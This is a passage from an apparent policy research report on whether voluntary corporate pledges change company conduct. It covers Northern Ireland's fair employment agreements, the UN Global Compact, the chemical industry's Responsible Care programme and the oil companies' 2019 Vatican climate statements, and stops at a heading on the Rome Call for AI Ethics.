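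Much of the rise in Catholics' share of full-time jobs would have happened without the legislation, though the commission has said that the legislation "was responsible for driving that change". Between 1990 and 2009 the number of Catholics of working age rose by 30% and the number of Protestants by 4%. Catholics were about 39.0% of the people available for work in 1990 and 44.9% in 2010, so population change alone accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 10.5 points by which their share of full-time jobs rose. The other 4.6 points closed a 4.1-point gap between their share of jobs and their share of the people available for work, and left a surplus of about 0.5 points. This split is rough, since the 2010 availability figure has a margin of error of 1.6 points and the monitoring began to cover smaller firms in 1992.

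The law alone does not explain even those 4.6 points. Catholics overtook Protestants in education, while the manufacturing sector, which had employed many Protestants, shrank. After the 1998 peace agreement, police reforms that included a form of quota helped to cut the Protestant share of security jobs, which had been 91.6% in 2001.

Unemployment followed a similar course. Rowland and colleagues compared Catholics and Protestants of similar age, education, health and family circumstances, and found that the gap in their unemployment rates fell in three steps:

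| Period | Gap at start (percentage points) | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| 1991–1994 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| 1997–2000 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

The Act came into force on 1 January 1990, so it can hardly explain much of the first fall. The timing of the second fall fits the law best, while the third coincides with the peace agreement and a long run of job growth. Northern Ireland had 29.6% more employee jobs in 2001 than in 1987. Rowland and colleagues think successive equality laws probably contributed, but they do not estimate by how much.

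### What the agreements did

Comparing employers with one another gives better evidence about the law, since they all faced the same population trends and peace process. McCrudden, Ford and Heath (2004), in *Legal regulation of affirmative action in Northern Ireland*, used yearly returns from 1990 to 2000 to compare employers that had made affirmative action agreements with the commission to those that had not. The workforces of employers with agreements changed significantly over the decade, and the researchers concluded that the agreements were probably an integral part of what was changing the labour market.

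McCrudden and colleagues extended the data to 2005. Agreements to recruit more Catholics or more Protestants raised employment of the group they targeted. A growing Catholic population can't explain the Protestant gains. Firms without agreements also became more mixed, however, so some of the gains may reflect a general trend. *Does affirmative action work?* (Muttarak, Hamill and colleagues, 2013) controlled for fixed differences between employers and again found larger gains at those with agreements, though only in some industries and in medium-sized firms.

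Voluntary agreements, about two thirds of the total, worked better than legally binding ones. McCrudden and colleagues suggest that managers carried out changes more wholeheartedly when the commission had persuaded them. There is also a selection effect, because the commission imposed binding agreements on employers that had refused voluntary ones. Even the voluntary agreements were not voluntary in the sense used in this report, because the employer already had a legal duty to review its workforce and was negotiating with a regulator that had its figures and could compel it to act.

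The same study found that agreeing to the MacBride Principles had no lasting effect on employers. American subsidiaries may already have had more professional personnel departments, which would leave less to improve. The comparison also covers only the years after 1990, when every company in it was subject to the Act, so it shows that the Principles added little to the law, but not what they would have done without it.

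The old declaration is a better guide to that. It asked for similar conduct from employers in the same place, though without the backing of clergy or a Nobel laureate, and it changed little. ARK's *The Fair Employment Legislation* reports a survey taken after the 1989 Act in which managers at 40% of companies said the Act had improved their personnel practices, and just under a third had introduced affirmative action. The two surveys asked different questions, but the contrast with the 85% who had noticed no effect from the 1976 Act is large. The new law added compulsory data and a regulator with the power to act on it.

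Schoolteachers were exempt from fair employment law until May 2024. Since then, their employers have made little progress in monitoring the religious background of staff and applicants, according to a paper from the Integrated Education Fund (2025), which supports schools that educate Catholic and Protestant children together.

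## The UN Global Compact and statistical studies of voluntary pledges

Sullivan's first code and the MacBride Principles each covered one country and at most a few hundred companies. Leon Sullivan in 1999 and the United Nations in 2000 launched codes that any company in the world could sign. These codes were vaguer, but so many companies have signed the UN's that researchers can compare signatories with other companies on a scale that was impossible in South Africa. Researchers have made similar comparisons for pledges that industries wrote themselves, without the backing of a church or UN agency.

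### Two global codes

Sullivan and Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, launched the Global Sullivan Principles in November 1999. Companies that endorsed them promised to respect human rights, offer equal opportunity, let employees organise, pay enough to cover basic needs, keep workplaces safe, compete fairly and help local communities. Sullivan died in 2001, and the code never spread far. Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, quotes John Ruggie, the political scientist who designed the UN's code, who wrote in 2002 that Sullivan's code had found little support outside the United States because it lacked the UN's social legitimacy. Ruggie was promoting a rival scheme, but the numbers support his claim that few backed Sullivan's code abroad.

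Annan had proposed that rival scheme, the UN Global Compact, to business leaders at Davos in January 1999, and launched it in New York on 26 July 2000. It began with nine principles and gained a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. Members promise:

- on human rights, to respect internationally recognised rights and avoid complicity in abuses;
- on labour, to let workers organise and bargain collectively, and to help end forced labour, child labour and discrimination in employment;
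- on the environment, to take a precautionary approach, promote greater responsibility and encourage cleaner technology;
- on corruption, to work against it in all its forms, including extortion and bribery.

None of the Compact's principles contains a number or a date. The UN took them from four of its own declarations and conventions, which many governments had already written into law. This seems to have left the Compact with little to add in South Africa. Hanks, Hamann and Sayers found that only 16 companies there had joined by March 2007, partly because the constitution and labour laws already covered most of the principles. Most of the people they interviewed thought the Compact had had little impact there.

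### Joining, reporting and removal

A company joins by having its chief executive send the UN secretary-general a letter supporting the ten principles. Tobacco manufacturers may not join. Members pay a yearly fee, which Thrall puts at no more than $20,000 even for the largest firms, and publish an annual report called a Communication on Progress. In it, the company must restate its support, describe practical steps it has taken and give any measurements of the results, but nobody at the UN checks whether the report is true.

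Ruggie and Georg Kell, the Compact's first director, defended this design. They wanted a forum in which companies would describe what they had done, discuss it with unions and campaigners, and learn from one another until good practices replaced bad ones. Kell said in 2010 that they had kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. The UN's own inspectors criticised the lack of adequate entry criteria and of an effective monitoring system, according to Common Dreams (2011). The disagreement is similar to the one between the Chayeses and Downs and colleagues about treaties, with the Compact relying on persuasion.

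The Compact can expel a member only for failing to report. In the late 2000s, according to CSRwire, a company that missed one deadline appeared on the website as "non-communicating", a second miss in a row made it "inactive", and after a year as inactive it was removed. The Compact first applied the rule in January 2008, to 394 companies. By 6 October 2009 it had removed 1,005, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*, and by March 2011 more than 2,000. It expelled another 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. The total had therefore passed 2,650 by the end of that year, not counting any removals between spring 2011 and the end of 2013.

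New members have more than replaced them. In the second half of 2014, 372 companies left this way and 729 joined. Membership grew from about 400 companies in 2002 to over 10,000 by April 2020, and the Compact has since put it above 20,000. Many members report late. After the deadline of 31 July 2026, the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* listed 4,941 members with overdue reports, and another version of the list has 4,715. Some of these will have been only a few weeks late.

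The rule penalises only failure to report, so a small consultancy that forgets its paperwork can lose its membership while a mining company that poisons a river and reports on time keeps it. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, shows how little a report can reveal. In 2012 it claimed the Compact's "advanced" level, which companies award themselves, and its chief executive wrote that the organisation was becoming financially sustainable. Barely a year later it needed a government bailout of 250 billion rand and could not meet the country's demand for electricity. The University of Stellenbosch Business School's *South Africa and the UN Global Compact* describes a review of the reports of 19 South African members. The reviewers judged that 74% of the companies treated the report mainly as a requirement to satisfy, 21% treated it mainly as public relations, and one company (5%) showed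 clear commitment.

### Did joining change American companies?

Critics have accused the Compact's members of "bluewashing", or using their association with the UN to hide a poor record. In *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2014) tested this accusation using yearly data from 2000 to 2010 on 2,950 companies listed on American stock markets. Only 42 of them had joined the Compact by the end of 2009.

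Berliner and Prakash measured conduct with ratings that analysts sold to ethical investors. Each year the analysts scored every company one or zero on each item in a list of "strengths", such as recycling programmes and human rights policies, and a list of "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour abuses in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treat the strengths as easy to earn. A company could get the point for clean energy merely by acknowledging that climate change affected its operations, whereas removing a concern usually meant changing the business. Earlier research by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel supports this reading. It found that a company's environmental concerns correlated with its actual pollution, both before and after the rating, while its strengths did not.

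In the three years before joining, companies that joined the Global Compact had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared the changes in the two groups, holding sales and profits constant. Joining was associated with about 1.1 additional strengths and 0.5 additional concerns per company.

Comparing changes accounts for differences between joiners and non-joiners that stay the same over time. It fails if joiners' conduct was already changing differently, as an oil company's might be if it signed because its scandals were multiplying. Berliner and Prakash tried two remedies. They matched each joiner with five non-joiners of similar size and profits, then repeated the matching within the same broad sector. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its conduct.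 Their instruments were the number of other companies in its sector that had already joined, in the United States and in seven other countries, on the theory that companies copy their peers.

The table gives the estimated effect of membership in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' ratings are spread.

| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All other companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
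| Companies of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar companies in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instrumental variables | +5.08 | +3.53 |

Concerns, for which a higher score is worse, rose in every version. In a further model that treated the ratings as simple counts, members did not significantly improve even on strengths. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap, visible steps and avoided costly ones, while enjoying the goodwill that came with the UN's name.

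The matched comparisons are the most believable of these. Effects of three and a half or five standard deviations are implausibly large, possibly because the instruments don't work as intended. Public anger at an industry could push its companies into the Compact and also lead analysts to record more concerns about them. Joining could itself attract attention, because child labor at a supplier makes a better news story if the company has advertised its support for human rights. Berliner and Prakash checked for this and found no sign that analysts watched members' concerns more closely, but their check could not control for lasting differences between individual companies. With only 42 joiners, the evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve them.

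### Where members did better

Li and Wu (2020), in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, found that privately owned companies had significantly fewer harmful incidents, such as pollution or labour abuses, after joining the Compact, but listed companies did not. They counted incidents at companies worldwide from 2007 to 2015, using a database compiled from news stories, regulators' documents and other sources in 15 languages.

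The size of the fall is uncertain. Kosdrosky (2017), in *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility*, describes an earlier version of the research, which covered 6,420 members, and puts the fall at "6.3 percent per month". This probably means that private companies had 6.3% fewer incidents in a typical month, since a fall of 6.3% every month would have more than halved the number within a year.

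Li and Wu's findings conflict less with Berliner and Prakash's than their headlines suggest. Berliner and Prakash studied only listed companies, and both teams found no real improvement among those. Li and Wu think this is because better conduct takes money from shareholders. Li's example is the clothing company Patagonia, whose chief executive can decide to buy organic cotton at a lower profit, while the head of a listed company has to justify that decision to investors. Listed companies that owned well-known consumer brands did improve, however, while companies further up the supply chain that sold only to other businesses did not, which fits the record of boycotts.

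Li and Wu tested whether private companies that were improving anyway had chosen to join, and whether the media covered them differently. Neither explained the result. Even so, it is hard to tell whether the Compact persuaded an owner to reform, which would be a constraint, or the owner decided to reform independently and signed in the same month. In both cases the company would show no improvement before joining and a clear one afterwards.

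A study can also get a favourable result by measuring something easier to change than pollution. Thrall measured whether companies answer their critics. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, collects allegations from unions, villagers and small organisations, asks the accused companies to respond, and publishes the replies or the lack of one. Thrall examined 1,515 such requests to the world's largest listed companies between 2004 and 2018. Members of the Compact were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members (range of uncertainty 5.2 to 24.0). This estimate allows for lasting differences between companies, so it depends on those that joined or left during the period. Because members might still have faced easier allegations, Thrall also compared replies to 81 allegations that each named at least four companies. Members were about 23 points more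 likely than non-members to answer the same accusation.

Thrall thinks that answering an allegation does a company less harm when it has the UN's name behind it, because it can admit to a problem and present it as a lapse in an otherwise decent record. The Danish shipping company Maersk is an example. In 2007 it ignored a request about labour law in China. It joined the Global Compact in 2009, and in 2010 it replied to a union federation's allegation that a contractor's workers had beaten up dockworkers in Mumbai. The reply mentioned that Maersk had signed the Compact, although this had no bearing on the beatings.

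Replying to criticism can lead a company to change its conduct. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany replied that it would go on importing Burmese gems because this was legal, and the reply provoked so much criticism that Tiffany stopped importing them two days later. But a reply may also be a polite denial, and Thrall did not measure whether the companies that replied went on to treat anyone better. If the explanation is right, the UN's name gave members legitimacy that made criticism less damaging, which is what makes people suspicious of endorsers. Thrall also does not claim that membership caused the replies, since some unobserved change, such as a new head of public affairs, could have led a company both to join and to reply.

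*United Nations Global Compact*, a 2025 student thesis, reports a milder version of the selection problem. Signatories scored higher than other companies on social and environmental ratings, but the others' scores were rising faster. Companies that joined during the study period improved modestly afterwards.

### Responsible Care, a pledge with no moral endorser

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is older than the Compact and makes a useful comparison because the industry's own trade association created it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association started the programme in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004). Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the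 public thinks an industry is dangerous or can't control itself. The association required its members to follow codes for preventing pollution and running plants safely, among other things. For roughly the first fifteen years, it did not require outside certification that they complied.

American chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers did not have to rely on companies' voluntary disclosures. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared plants whose owners belonged to the programme with other chemical plants and found that members were cleaning up more slowly. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). The fall in members' emissions therefore cannot be credited to the programme.

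However, the members might have differed from other companies, perhaps because their plants were older or dirtier and so harder to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. A company decides on membership for all its plants together, so trouble at its plant in Texas can lead it to enrol its plant in Ohio. They used the features of a company's other plants to predict whether a plant would join, and then looked at that plant's pollution. Plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years of ordinary progress.

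Their results for accidents point the other way. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two researchers studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly 69%. The programme was voluntary and unaudited in both cases. But an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from a steady release of chemicals. Companies may therefore have followed the safety codes out of self-interest. If so, some of this reduction does not count as constraint under the strict test.

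In 2005 the association made certification by an outside auditor a compulsory part of the programme. According to a government report that King cites, King and Lenox's work contributed to this change (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared member plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, from 1995 to 2010. Berliner and Prakash report that the study found members polluted less than non-members once the audits began. Because the members, the industry and the trade association were much the same as before, this is about as close as the research on pledges comes to isolating the effect of outside monitoring. Some of the improvement may instead be a response to the embarrassment that earlier studies had caused members.

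Audits don't guarantee that companies improve. The international environmental standard ISO 14001 requires companies to pass an outside audit, but the studies that Berliner and Prakash review found mixed results. American plants that adopted the standard complied better with the Clean Air Act, and Mexican plants reported better compliance, but British sites showed no improvement in their dealings with regulators. Precise targets also seem to help. Firms that joined the American government's 33/50 programme, which asked them to cut certain toxic emissions by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, reduced them more than firms that stayed out. Firms in Climate Wise, an energy department programme, appear to have done little they would not have done anyway.

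Most international pledges have no arrangements for monitoring or enforcement. Thrall reports that of the roughly 400 schemes that companies and public bodies have set up together in about the past two decades, 13% have arrangements for monitoring and 8% have a means of enforcement.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a one-page *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. In it, 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no targets and required no monitoring or reporting. No moral authority had written or approved it, and its influence was supposed to come from the signatures.

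The accounting scholars Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries. Signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. This comparison shows little about the effect of signing, but it does suggest that the selection effect can run in the opposite direction from the one endorsers usually worry about. Before joining, the Compact's American members also had more concerns against them than other companies did. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a good name, and it has no reason to hold back where signing imposes almost no burden.

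If the worst companies are the most eager to sign, simply comparing signatories with other companies will understate a pledge's effect. The pledge could improve its signatories a good deal and still leave them behind the others.

### Does an endorser add anything?

None of these researchers compared companies that signed an endorsed pledge with companies that signed the same pledge without an endorser. Their results therefore can't show directly whether endorsement by the UN or a bishop changes what a company does. Comparing the Compact with Responsible Care doesn't answer this question either, because the two differ in almost everything else, including their requirements and the industries they cover.

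The indirect evidence suggests that an endorser affects who signs more than how they behave. The Compact and the Global Sullivan Principles appeared within a year of each other and contained many of the same commitments, and Annan endorsed both. But only the Compact belonged to the UN, and it became by far the larger. Membership has since gained financial value. In April 2019 it became an important criterion for inclusion in the S&P 500 ESG Index, a list of American companies for investors who care about social and environmental conduct, and eligible companies became more likely to join the Compact and stay in it.

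Listed American companies in the Compact did not behave better for having the UN's backing. In Responsible Care, which never involved a moral authority, members began to pollute less than their competitors after auditing began. The best evidence that the UN's name itself has an effect is Thrall's finding, which is about companies answering letters. An endorser that wanted a greater effect could lend its name only to companies that agreed to an audit. The UN could do this without changing the ten principles, though it would probably lose a large share of its members.

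## The oil companies' climate statements at the Vatican in 2019

In June 2019, the year before the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the heads of ten large oil companies signed two short statements on climate change after a meeting at the Vatican. They undertook less than members of the UN Global Compact, who have to file a yearly report. The press treated the statements as serious promises. Associated Press' *Major oil companies commit to carbon pricing at Vatican* described a pledge that followed a personal appeal from Pope Francis. Warner (2019), in *Pope Francis Just Convinced These Big Oil CEOs to Alter Their Message*, wrote that the companies had vowed to adhere to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments agreed to try to keep global warming well below 2°C. Neither statement mentions the treaty, and the one on carbon pricing is mostly about what governments should do.

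### The meetings of 2018 and 2019

The Vatican's department for integral human development and the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana, organised both meetings. The first, on 8 and 9 June 2018, drew about 50 people. *Pope Francis to the Oil Industry*, published by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), lists the heads of ExxonMobil, BP, Eni, Equinor and Occidental among them, along with Larry Fink of the investment manager BlackRock. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the meeting was private, and energy experts and climate campaigners doubted beforehand that it would be more than a public relations opportunity.

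Pope Francis had spoken more bluntly than the companies did in the statements they later signed. In *Address of the Holy Father*, Francis (2018) credited them with assessing climate risk more carefully, but called the continued search for new fossil fuel reserves "even more worrying" than the high level of emissions.

Seventy executives, investors and academics attended the second meeting, on 13 and 14 June 2019, according to the organisers' press release, *The Energy Transition & Care for Our Common Home* (University of Notre Dame, 2019). The Vatican did not publish the programme or guest list in advance. In his *Address of the Holy Father* (2019), Francis spoke of a climate emergency, called carbon pricing "essential" and asked for open, standardised reporting of climate risk. He then took questions.

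Thirty-one people signed the statement on carbon pricing and 34 signed the one on disclosure. The chief executives of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Occidental, BP, Shell, Total, Eni, Equinor and Repsol signed both. So did senior figures from BlackRock and several pension funds, the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, and Georg Kell, the Global Compact's first director. John Jenkins, a priest and then president of Notre Dame, also signed. Pope Francis did not sign either statement, though both open by citing him.

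Jenkins and Cardinal Peter Turkson, who headed the Vatican department, explained why they held such meetings in a joint statement that the University of Notre Dame published. They argued that economics, technology and regulation could not settle the energy transition by themselves, so it needed "a moral voice", which the Vatican could offer because of Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Jenkins told the Associated Press that the commitments "won't solve the problem themselves" but were important first steps. Schellnhuber was more hopeful, telling Warner that the old narratives of denial were now buried and that it would be "really hard to go back on what was discussed". The organisers were relying on the executives' consciences and on their reluctance to be seen going back on their word. Outsiders can judge the executives' consciences only by what the companies did next.

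### What the signatories agreed to

A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release, through a tax or a market in a limited number of permits. Burning fossil fuel then costs more, which gives companies and households a reason to use less or switch to something cleaner.

In the University of Notre Dame's *Participant Statement on Carbon Pricing* (2019), the signatories agreed that governments should set "reliable and economically meaningful" carbon prices, high enough to change what businesses and consumers do, while protecting poor communities and supporting economic growth. They did not suggest a price. They added that winning such policies "requires transparency, the advocacy and ongoing engagement" of the energy sector, investors, political leaders, consumers and civil society. This is the only sentence that includes a task for oil companies, and they share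 it with all the other groups listed. Still, because of this sentence, a company's lobbying is a fair test of whether it meant what it signed.

The University of Notre Dame's *Participant Statement on Climate Risk Disclosures* (2019) is closer to a promise, because it covers what companies themselves should publish. They "should provide clarity for investors" about their plans and spending as the world moves away from fossil fuels. But the next sentence asks for disclosures "consistent with the reporting obligations in their particular jurisdictions", which a company could read as whatever the law already required. The signatories also encouraged companies to work with the voluntary reporting recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, and to test how their strategies would fare if the world limited warming to 2°C or less.

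Neither statement contains a date or names a monitor or a penalty. The signatories also avoided the harder things Francis had asked for. Schellnhuber told Warner that participants disagreed about whether to write "below 2°C" or the 1.5°C the pope used in his speech, and that they chose the softer figure. Neither statement mentions new reserves, which Francis had complained about the year before.

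For some companies the carbon pricing statement repeated an old position. Exxon's chief executive had backed a carbon tax in 2009, and in 2018 the company pledged $1 million to a campaign for one. A Shell spokesman said in 2018 that the company had "long supported" government carbon pricing. The statement was probably a bigger change for Occidental and ConocoPhillips. *Rhetoric to reality* (2019), published two weeks after the meeting by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, described both as having kept a low profile on the subject.

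EDF also wanted the companies to make the statement meaningful by supporting federal climate laws that included a carbon price, giving political donations to lawmakers who favoured climate action, and being open about how they used their influence in the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main US trade association. API had long opposed carbon pricing, and Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, was its chairman. EDF had reason to be sceptical, because BP had donated $13 million to defeat a carbon tax on the ballot in Washington State, although it later supported a different carbon pricing bill there. Chevron had also broken a public promise by backing the Trump administration's loosening of methane rules.

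### Lobbying for a carbon price

House Oversight Committee's *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry’s Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021) is the fullest count of what four of the signatories did in Washington. Democratic staff went through the companies' quarterly lobbying reports from 2011 to 2021 and counted each time a report named a particular bill:

| Company | Lobbying on all bills | On carbon pricing bills | Share |
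|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 3,292 | 18 | 0.55% |
| Chevron | 1,861 | 8 | 0.4% |
| BP | 956 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Shell | 904 | 4 | 0.4% |

API reported no lobbying on any carbon pricing bill. The five organisations filed 1,670 reports, and 938 of them mentioned tax.

These numbers are damaging, but they don't measure the effect of the Vatican statement. The committee's staff did not separate the years before June 2019 from those after, so a company that began to lobby for a carbon price in 2020 would be hard to spot. The count also doesn't distinguish lobbying for a bill from lobbying against it, and a company might reasonably do little lobbying on a bill that had no chance of passing. The committee's Democratic majority was investigating the industry and had its own reasons to choose unflattering comparisons. Even so, 33 mentions in over ten years is very little for a policy that all four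 companies publicly supported. The staff judged the companies by what they said on their websites and in their annual reports, and never cited the Vatican statement. Critics can hold companies to a public statement only if they remember it, and two years later this one seems to have played no part in the best-known investigation of the companies' sincerity.

The record is most mixed on trade associations. Total left API in January 2021, the first global oil major to do so (S&P Global, 2021). Total (2021) listed disagreements over methane rules, subsidies for electric vehicles and carbon pricing, and objected that API had supported candidates who opposed American membership of the Paris Agreement. Leaving the industry's strongest lobby probably reduced Total's influence in Washington, so this may be the best candidate among the ten companies for a decision constrained by the Vatican statements.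 But Total attributed the decision to its own May 2020 climate plan and its yearly reviews of its trade associations, and did not mention the Vatican.

Two months later API endorsed carbon pricing, a change EDF had called for. The signatories were among API's largest dues payers, so they may have helped bring it about. The endorsement was also likely a response to the climate measures that the new administration and Democrats in Congress were preparing, as Axios' *Top U.S. oil lobbying group officially endorses carbon pricing* (2021) suggests. A carbon price would have looked better to the industry than some of the alternatives, much as a tougher Sullivan code looked better to American companies than leaving South Africa.

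### The Exxon recording

In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, posed as recruitment consultants and recorded a Zoom call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington. In Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, McCoy said Exxon knew that nobody was going to propose a carbon tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point" when the company was asked what it was for. He thought the American Petroleum Institute had endorsed carbon pricing because "they've got nothing else".

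Woods called the remarks "disturbing and inaccurate" in *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing* and repeated that a carbon price was essential to reaching net zero emissions. Exxon said that McCoy and a former colleague, whom the reporters had also recorded, had no part in developing its policies. It also said it was discussing other measures, such as rules for particular sectors, because a carbon tax lacked broad support.

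McCoy thought a job might be on offer, and may have been showing off. One lobbyist's opinion also can't establish why a company's board holds a position. The older public statements that Unearthed sets beside the recording are better evidence. In 2009 Rex Tillerson, then Exxon's chief executive, backed a carbon tax as an alternative to the stricter permit-trading scheme that the incoming Obama administration favoured. In 2013, when the permit-trading bill had failed and was no longer a threat, Tillerson said, "I would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". *Mitigate global warming, spare further injustice to poor, pope tells oil execs* (Glatz, 2019) reports that critics noted at the time that the carbon tax plan Exxon paid to promote in 2018 would also have limited climate lawsuits against the company. Exxon pledged only $1 million to the plan over two years, while spending about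 $11 million a year on federal lobbying. Fortune (2022) reported that it had spent more on lobbying against other environmental measures, such as national bans on petrol cars.

The Climate Leadership Council, a group that promotes a carbon tax, suspended Exxon over the recording within weeks, according to Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*. Exxon called the decision "disappointing and counterproductive". The council could do this because Exxon was a member, whereas the Vatican had only a list of signatories.

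The organisers met again by video that September to discuss how to protect workers and poor communities during the energy transition. The University of Notre Dame's *Vatican and Notre Dame host third Dialogue on Energy Transition* lists 22 panellists, none of whom ran an oil company, and contains no review of what the signatories had done since 2019.

### Carbon pricing since 2021

In 2022 Congress passed a fee on methane that oil and gas producers release, starting at $900 a ton. This price on a greenhouse gas was much narrower than the economy-wide price on emissions that the American Petroleum Institute (API) had endorsed. In February 2025 Congress voted to strike down the rules for collecting the fee. The institute's *API Applauds Passage of Resolution to End EPA’s Duplicative Methane Fee* (2025) called it a "duplicative, punitive tax". Most of the major companies released too little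 methane to owe the fee, according to Newsday, so their trade association was opposing a charge that would have fallen mainly on other producers. An association can consistently favour a broad carbon price and oppose a narrow one, but Congress had enacted only the narrow one.

The American Petroleum Institute's *Agenda for Affordable, Reliable & Secure American Energy* (2026), which sets out its policy goals for the year, does not mention a carbon price. The institute wants more drilling leases, faster permits, and protection from European climate rules and from lawsuits by American states. Balkan Green Energy News' *Big Oil companies with greenwashing PR represent as environmentally responsible* reports that all the largest Western oil companies except Total (now TotalEnergies) were still members of the institute when InfluenceMap, a group that tracks companies' climate lobbying, reviewed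 them. InfluenceMap found that none of the companies lobbied in line with the Paris Agreement.

Some signatories have a better record than this suggests. TotalEnergies supported carbon pricing measures in the European Union's climate package, according to InfluenceMap's database LobbyMap. This counts for more than support for an American carbon tax, because the European measures were actual legislation. Shell publishes a review of its trade associations, the kind of openness EDF had asked for. Shell found that it was fully aligned with 37 of 49 associations and partly aligned with the other 12, according to GreenTech Lead's *Shell Expands Climate and Energy Transition Lobbying in 2025*. It still pays those 12 between $8 million and $15 million, according to National Sustainability News' *Shell's not so sure*.

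Exxon now lobbies for carbon accounting rules and for standards that limit the carbon emissions associated with a product. NLPC, a conservative group that files shareholder proposals, has complained that Exxon is among the most aggressive corporate advocates of new carbon regulation and favours rules that require infrastructure it already owns. If this is right, Exxon lobbies hard for climate policy when the policy would earn it money, so a lack of opportunity is less likely to explain why it has done so little to promote a carbon tax.

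### Disclosure

The companies did better on disclosure, where investors had been pressing them for years. In 2017 Exxon's shareholders, including religious investors, voted by a wide margin for a yearly report on how climate policies would affect its oil and gas reserves. Mark Campanale, the founder of Carbon Tracker, which studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, signed both Vatican statements. He welcomed the one on disclosure but noted that its requests resembled those in many existing shareholder resolutions.

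After the meeting, Total published a report on its path to net zero emissions, Chevron published one on its climate lobbying, and Shell's annual report for 2020 gave its total emissions as 1.38 billion tonnes. Such figures helped critics. For example, the House committee's staff could calculate that the carbon capture projects Chevron had advertised, which would save about 5 million tonnes a year, amounted to 0.7% of the 697 million tonnes the company was responsible for in 2019.

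In 2025 the International Energy Agency scored oil companies' sustainability reporting out of 25. BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Eni, Shell and TotalEnergies, which all signed the Vatican statements, averaged 20.4. State-owned national companies averaged 8.0 and smaller independent producers 8.9. Occidental scored among the top five independents.

The gap in scores between the seven signatories and the other companies is most likely due almost entirely to who was invited to sign. The seven are large companies with shares on Western stock markets, where investors and regulators expect this kind of reporting, while several of the lowest-scoring companies belong to governments such as those of Iran, Libya and Turkmenistan. Saudi Aramco and Brazil's Petrobras did not sign and scored about as well as the seven. Without scores from before 2019, there is no way to tell how much the signatories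 improved, but the Vatican statement most likely described a change that shareholders had already forced.

### Production and emissions targets

The Vatican statements contain no targets for production, emissions or spending on renewable energy. The companies' later decisions on these matters therefore break no promise made there, but are evidence of whether the companies have moved towards the low-carbon future that both statements call for.

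When Woods signed, Exxon was already planning to raise its output from 4 million barrels a day to 5 million by 2025. Several European signatories did set long-term climate goals but have since retreated. In February 2025, Equinor planned to increase its fossil fuel production by 10% and halve its spending on renewables to "create shareholder value for decades to come", according to the law firm CMS's *Energy Transition 2025* (2025). TotalEnergies plans to cut its low-carbon investment by $500 million in 2026, to $3 billion, or 20% of its total investment, according to S&P Global.

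According to Rystad Energy's *The Majors' Portfolio Investments* (2026), the big Western companies now expect to spend $45 billion more on finding and producing oil and gas from 2025 to 2027 than they told investors in 2023.

Carbon Tracker, whose founder Campanale signed alongside the oil companies, has been grading those companies. Sustainable Investor's *Oil and Gas Firms More Divergent from Climate Science* reports that every company in one assessment planned to increase production, and that BP, Eni and Shell had all received lower grades than the year before. Carbon Tracker judged the companies' strategies incompatible with keeping warming to 1.7°C. Carbon Tracker (2026) still finds a gap between the companies' emissions targets and their strategies.

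In 2018 Francis asked the signatories to stop looking for new reserves. If they had agreed, much of this spending would clearly break their pledge. Critics have much less basis for accusing them of breaking the 2019 statements, because a company can expand its drilling every year while agreeing that governments should tax the emissions.

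## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and the Vatican's dealings with AI companies

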